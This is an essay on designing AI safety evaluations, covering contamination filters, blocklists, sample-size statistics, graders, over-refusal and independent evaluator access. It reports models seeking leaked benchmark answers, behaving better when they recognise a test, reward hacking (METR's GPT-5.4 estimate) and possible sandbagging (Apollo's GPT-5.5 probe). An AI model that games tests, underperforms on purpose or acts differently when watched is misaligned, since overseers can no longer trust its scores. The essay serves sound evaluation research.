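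For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic marked 12 leaked answers as wrong, which gave a score of 82.62%. Counting them as correct would have given 83.57%. The true figure is probably in between, since the Opus 4.6 rerun suggests that a model can often find the answer without the leak.

These corrections are too small to change anyone's view of either model. A model's ability to recognise a test and look for its answers is more worrying, because the developer then has to catch this in the transcripts. Anthropic's first check of Opus 4.6's single-agent results missed three cases that a better check later found.

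### Filters and marker strings

According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents from its training data if they contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, or if more than 40% of their 20-token sequences matched a test (a token is a word or part of a word). It also removed files containing a distinctive string, often called a canary, that test builders add so that developers can find and exclude those files.

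Reworded questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, still got into the training data, along with official solutions and answers written by other models. On one question, Opus 4.5 made mistakes in its working and reached 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671. It then gave the correct answer, 237, which it had presumably memorised.

When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced this set of filters, it removed less than 1% of the reworded duplicates they had found. No single method they tried removed more than 6.5%. Most of these filters are designed to catch shared wording, so they were likely to miss reworded duplicates.

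A marker string takes almost no effort to add, but it only works if developers look for it and everyone who copies the test also copies the marker. Someone who posts a single question on a forum probably won't include it. Anthropic has also suggested attaching markers to models' answers on public tests, because such answers had leaked into its own training data.

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, but they can sometimes test whether it contains an exact copy of a benchmark. *Excess Separability* describes a method that compares the probability a model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. If the model wasn't trained on the benchmark, the order should make no difference, so a clearly higher probability for the published order is strong evidence that the training data included the file. The method needs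 access to the model's probabilities, and it doesn't detect paraphrases.

### Private tests and the case of K-Bench

Keeping the questions private prevents most leaks, but outsiders then have to trust results they can't check. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. This is a good compromise because outsiders can eventually check the work. Even private questions can leak, because a researcher testing a commercial model normally has to send them to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies typically don't train on such data, but they kept some extra problems in reserve in case one did.

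*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) uses longer-lasting secrecy to protect a test of how models handle conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays 200 simulated patients and also grades the conversations. The researchers publish their methods, overall results and a leaderboard, but withhold the prompts, the schedules that control what each patient reveals and when, the scoring examples and the transcripts. They point out that rival benchmarks with open materials allow replication but also let developers train models against known scenarios.

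This conflicts with Anthropic's eighth criterion, which asks for documentation and reproducibility. Vowels and colleagues report that the automated grader matched the clinicians' agreed rating on 94.2% of items. Outsiders can't recalculate that figure or read the conversations to judge whether the patients are believable. The secrecy is defensible, because a model could learn the right phrases for 200 known patients and still fail a real one. An independent auditor with access to the withheld material could check much of this without making it public.

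### Search blocklists

The Sonnet 4.6 system card includes Anthropic's blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. The search tools blocked any web address that contained a listed pattern. Some patterns covered whole sites, such as Hugging Face, where people share datasets, and others covered a single blog post or social-media message. Another model then reviewed the transcripts for leaks, and staff checked the ones it flagged.

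Anthropic's blocklist was longer by the time the company tested Opus 4.8 that May. For BrowseComp, it also blocked any page whose text contained the benchmark's name. A blocklist can only cover leaks someone has already found, and blocking a whole site removes useful pages along with those that contain leaks. Changing the list makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, so Anthropic reran BrowseComp on its earlier models. Publishing the list helps other testers reproduce the setup, but it also shows readers where to find the answers.

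### Questions written after training

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.8 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place on 21 and 22 March, after the company had collected almost all of the model's training data. Opus 4.8 scored 96.7%, compared with 69.3% for Opus 4.7. The timing is strong evidence that memorised answers do not explain the high score.

But the olympiad has only six problems, and they require proofs, which are hard to grade. Anthropic had three AI models mark each proof and took the lowest mark. It also tested Opus 4.8 on 71 problems drawn from mathematics papers that appeared in March and April, and the model scored 71.82%.

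New questions can end up in the training data of later models, so each generation of models needs another set, and nobody can be sure that the new set is as hard as the last. Mathematics is unusual in having a steady supply of new problems with checkable answers, partly from annual contests. No such contest produces questions about biological weapons, so specialists would have to write each new set, at considerable cost.

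### When a model recognises a safety test

If a test of dangerous knowledge leaks into the training data, the model will look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is. The developer may then add safeguards that the model doesn't need, which costs money but errs on the side of caution. The developer could also dismiss a high score as memorisation when the model really is dangerous.

A test of behaviour is meant to show what a model would do in real use. A model that was trained on text about the test scenario, or that recognises the scenario as artificial, may behave better than usual and so look safer than it is.

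Anthropic looked for this effect in an earlier version of Opus 4.8. It identified patterns in the model's internal activity associated with tests and monitoring, suppressed them, and ran 200 simulated scenarios. Deception, cooperation with misuse and other bad behaviour increased moderately. Suppressing unrelated patterns also increased bad behaviour, though by less. The procedure made the model's output worse in general, so some of the increase may have come from damage to the model. Anthropic tentatively concluded that recognising a test may make the model modestly more honest and thorough.

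A model can recognise a test it has never seen, so keeping tests secret doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic compared simulated coding sessions with its employees' real ones. Even the simulations based on real sessions produced stronger internal signs of test recognition than the real sessions did. Invented scenarios that did not involve coding sessions produced much stronger signs. Making scenarios more realistic therefore seems to help, but it did not remove the difference.

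The second criterion works best for a fixed set of questions that a model answers without web access. Even for these, a builder should treat reworded copies of the questions in the training data as seriously as exact ones. Anthropic's 2024 wording doesn't include two other precautions that a builder has to take: controlling what a model with web access can find during the test and, for a test of behaviour, checking whether the model can tell the test from real use.

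## How guidance from 2026 changes the criteria

Anthropic has since published two more guides to building evaluations, both mainly about how models behave. The 2024 criteria mainly concerned dangerous capability, so differences between the old and new advice don't necessarily mean the company changed its mind. *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm and of how severe that harm would be. A model could cause harm by complying with a harmful request, such as one for self-harm instructions, or by answering a harmless question incorrectly, such as one about the right dose of a drug.

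Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives the more detailed advice. It is an undated guide for applicants to a $5 million grant programme on how AI affects users' wellbeing, and it lists fourteen qualities of a good evaluation and seven common faults.

| Subject | 2024 criteria | Wellbeing guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | ASL-3, ASL-4 or human-expert level | Hard enough to separate frontier models |
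| Contamination | Keep the test out of training data | Avoid contamination |
| Volume | 1,000 or 10,000 tasks rather than 100 | At least 100 complex or 1,000 simple items |
| Specialists | Write or review the material | Also help validate it, especially borderline cases |
| Format | Consider alternatives to multiple choice | Realistic conversations, with a validated grader |
| Efficiency | Automated, with minimal setup | No equivalent |
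| Expert baseline | Often useful | No equivalent |
| Construct | No separate criterion | Define exactly what the test measures |
| Over-refusal | No equivalent | Measure it alongside harm |
| Severity | A high score should worry experts | Report results by severity level |
| Test environment | No equivalent | Match the product and the risk |

Expert baselines could have been useful for wellbeing evaluations too. If clinicians had answered the same messages as the model, their answers would have shown how often a good professional gets the borderline cases wrong.

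### How many questions are enough

The questions in an evaluation are a sample of all the questions its builder could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Evan Miller applies ordinary sampling statistics to this problem in his 2024 Anthropic paper on error bars.

Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, and each answer scores 1 or 0. The average is *p*. A right answer is 1 − *p* away from the average and a wrong one is *p* away, so the variance of one answer (the average squared distance) is:

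*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true value, is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. At *p* = 0.5, that margin is about 10 percentage points either way for 100 questions, 3 points for 1,000 and 1 point for 10,000.

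Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Going from 100 questions to 1,000 cuts the margin by nearly 7 percentage points, while adding another 9,000 cuts it by only about 2. The statistical case for Anthropic's preference for 1,000 questions over 100 is therefore much stronger than the case for preferring 10,000 over 1,000.

In the wellbeing guidance, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. The minimum is presumably lower for multi-turn tests because long conversations take more work to write and run. But if each conversation gets a single pass or fail, 100 of them still leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

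The formula also fails when a model passes every conversation, because it gives a margin of zero at *p* = 1. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is roughly 3/*n*. So a model that gives no harmful replies in 100 conversations could still have a failure rate of 3%, and one that gives none in 1,000 could still have a rate of 0.3%. The minimum of 100 looks small for failures that are rare but serious. Builders can partly compensate by writing conversations in which failure is especially likely, but the measured failure rate no longer describes ordinary use.

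This assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose a builder writes ten variants of each of 100 scenarios. A model that misreads a scenario will probably fail several of its variants, so the later variants add less information than new scenarios would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a group. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 1,000 questions then give as much information as about 180 independent ones, and the margin of error is 7 points instead of 3.

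Anthropic also recommends running the test several times and averaging the scores. This reduces the noise from a model answering the same question differently on different runs, but not the noise from which questions the builder happened to write.

Comparisons between models are more precise when both answer the same questions, because a hard set then lowers both scores. Suppose one model scores 51.5% and another 48.5%. If each answered its own set of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be luck. If both answered the same 1,000 questions, and just one model was right on only 10% of them (the first on 6.5%, the second on 3.5%), the margin falls to about 2 points, and the gap is probably real.

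Testers don't always have to run a large set of questions in full. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method that Anthropic used to put models and benchmarks on one scale to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, roughly ten questions were enough if the tester chose each one based on the model's earlier answers. This cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. The benchmark is no cheaper to build, though, because someone still has to write the full set and run many models on it to learn which questions are informative.

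More questions also can't correct a systematic error. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. A model with a true pass rate of 50% will then average 52.5%, however long the test is. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, which is large enough to hide the 2.5-point error. With 10,000 questions, the margin is about 1 point, so the result is precise but still wrong. Adding questions doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, either.

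### Formats, graders and experts

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, shows the weakness of multiple choice by asking readers to name the capital of Laos, then asking again with four options: London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can't answer the first question can answer the second by elimination. Blind guessing also raises scores. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 55%.

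An AI grader can score open answers and whole conversations, and it can mark far more of them than human experts have time for, but it also makes mistakes. In 2024 Anthropic mentioned model grading only as one format to consider. It now asks wellbeing researchers to check the grader against human experts' labels, report how well they agree, and read some of the transcripts themselves. It also suggests splitting a complicated judgement into several pass-or-fail questions, which makes it easier to see where a grader goes wrong.

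A sensible check starts with several experts marking the same responses independently. If they often disagree, the rubric is probably too vague for an AI grader to apply reliably either. The builder then compares the grader's marks with the experts'. The overall agreement rate can be misleading here. If 95% of the responses are safe, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 95% of the time while missing every harmful reply. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

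kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Observed agreement and chance agreement are both 95% in this example, so kappa is zero. The share of harmful replies that the grader caught is also worth reporting, and is easier to understand than kappa.

Anthropic lists using a model to grade itself or a related model among the common faults, mainly because such models are likely to share mistakes. A model that mistakes an unsafe dose for a safe one will recommend it and then mark the recommendation as correct. K-Bench uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its grader, which would weaken its results for any OpenAI model.

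The experts' job is also different in a wellbeing test. One chemist can usually check the answer to a chemistry question, but competent clinicians may disagree about whether a chatbot should have suggested a crisis line earlier in a conversation. This is probably why Anthropic particularly wants experts' help with cases on the border between pass and fail.

*Best Practice* is a guide to automated evaluations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It warns that the decision to automate can also push evaluators towards testing what a machine can easily score and away from what they want to know. A builder who gave too much weight to Anthropic's 2024 efficiency criterion could make this mistake.

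### Defining what a test measures

The first quality on Anthropic's wellbeing list is a clear definition of the construct, which is what the test is supposed to measure, including what counts as a pass or a fail. In 2024 Anthropic warned that first drafts often fail to capture the intended ability, but it did not make such a definition one of its ten criteria.

The International Network guide also tells evaluators to define the construct before they start, then explain why their tasks measure it and say what the test leaves out. Because the guide largely concerns capability tests and excludes tests of propensity, the shift from capability to behaviour doesn't explain this addition.

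In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined how well existing benchmarks measure the concepts they are meant to. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by intended concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and compared every pair of rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Two bias benchmarks should produce similar rankings, and those rankings should be closer to each other than to a reasoning benchmark's.

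Model rankings on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly, so a claim that one model is less biased than another may depend on which bias benchmark the developer chose. Rankings on capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly between concepts as within them, so a "reasoning" score may add little information to a "knowledge" score. Benchmarks with similar designs sometimes produced more similar rankings than benchmarks of the same concept.

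The researchers also looked at the Bias Benchmark for QA, whose results had once misled Anthropic's team. Ranking models by their accuracy on this benchmark produced an order closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, this accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report in recent commercial releases.

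A weak correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because two tests may measure different but equally valid kinds of bias. The researchers assigned the shared labels themselves, and many are broad. Capability benchmarks may correlate strongly partly because better models are better at most things. The study left out multi-turn tests, so it provides little evidence about the long conversations that Anthropic wants in wellbeing evaluations.

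Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that safety benchmarks overlap heavily, which seems to contradict the safety result. But they used a different and smaller set of benchmarks, and three factors explained most of the differences between models: refusal strictness, truthfulness and what they call contextual harm. Safety benchmarks that measure the same factor could overlap heavily, while other safety benchmarks measure a different one. If so, both findings support the advice to define the construct more narrowly than "safety".

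### Over-refusal and severity

Anthropic says a wellbeing test should count as failures both harmful replies and refusals or hedging on requests that the model should answer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index on 1 December, explains that if a test contained only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. Any weighting involves a judgement about which failure is worse. In an ordinary average weighted 70 to 30 in favour of refusals, a model that refused everything would score 70%, so readers need to see both rates as well as the total. Artificial Analysis also limited the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns, and left out areas such as manipulation, where the right response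 is a matter of judgement. Wellbeing researchers can't avoid those areas, so their tests are harder to score.

A single score also hides how serious the failures are. Two models may both fail 5% of a test, one by being tactless and the other by encouraging someone to hurt themselves. Anthropic therefore asks for results broken down by severity. But if a builder divides 100 conversations equally among four levels, each level has only 25, and the margin of error at a 50% pass rate is about 20 percentage points. Comparing models at the most severe level therefore takes many more conversations than the suggested minimum.

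### Matching the test setup to the claim

Anthropic also asks that the test environment match the risk. Someone worried about a consumer chatbot should test the chatbot itself rather than the API (the interface programmers use to access the model), because the two can behave differently.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published on 29 May, applies a similar idea to capability and safeguard tests. OpenAI focuses on the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry failed steps. The right harness depends on the claim:

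- To estimate what a model can do at its best, testers should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use the same harness or set of harnesses.
- To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker they have in mind.

OpenAI cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on the model's ability. A quick test on a shared framework, as the 2024 criteria recommend, may be fair for comparing models but still badly understate what a determined attacker could do.

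OpenAI also wants testers to check for five things that can distort a score: contamination, refusals, broken tasks, reward hacking (getting credit through a shortcut) and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse). The 2024 list explicitly covered only contamination, although reading transcripts would catch some of the others. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the transcripts and METR discounted successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

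Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, let GPT-5.5 know that high scores might lead to the removal of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence against sandbagging than they first appear.

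OpenAI leaves open how outside testers should evaluate misalignment or a model's propensities. Anthropic's two guides cover part of that gap.

### Independence and access

Anthropic called for third-party evaluations in 2024, but none of its ten criteria concerned the evaluator's independence or access to the company. Anthropic addressed both on 15 October 2026, when it announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outside evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says they need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

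A month earlier, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had signed a letter with stricter terms, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and their pay should not depend on what they find. They should have the same access as highly privileged employees and be protected from retaliation for unflattering findings. The company could temporarily redact sensitive details but could not otherwise stop publication. Anthropic didn't use its general right to veto METR's May review, but having that right would not have met this condition. Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations that would benefit from such arrangements, but the conditions are reasonable.

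OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

Even full access does not guarantee useful results, a concern Brookings raises in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

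Some evidence supports the second worry. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, reviewed 449 evaluation reports by outside organisations. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Companies may have fixed some of the problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluators, so the true rate of inaction could be much lower. The reports also predate Anthropic's announcement of METR's new access. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying the fixes, based on oversight in industries such as drugs and transport.
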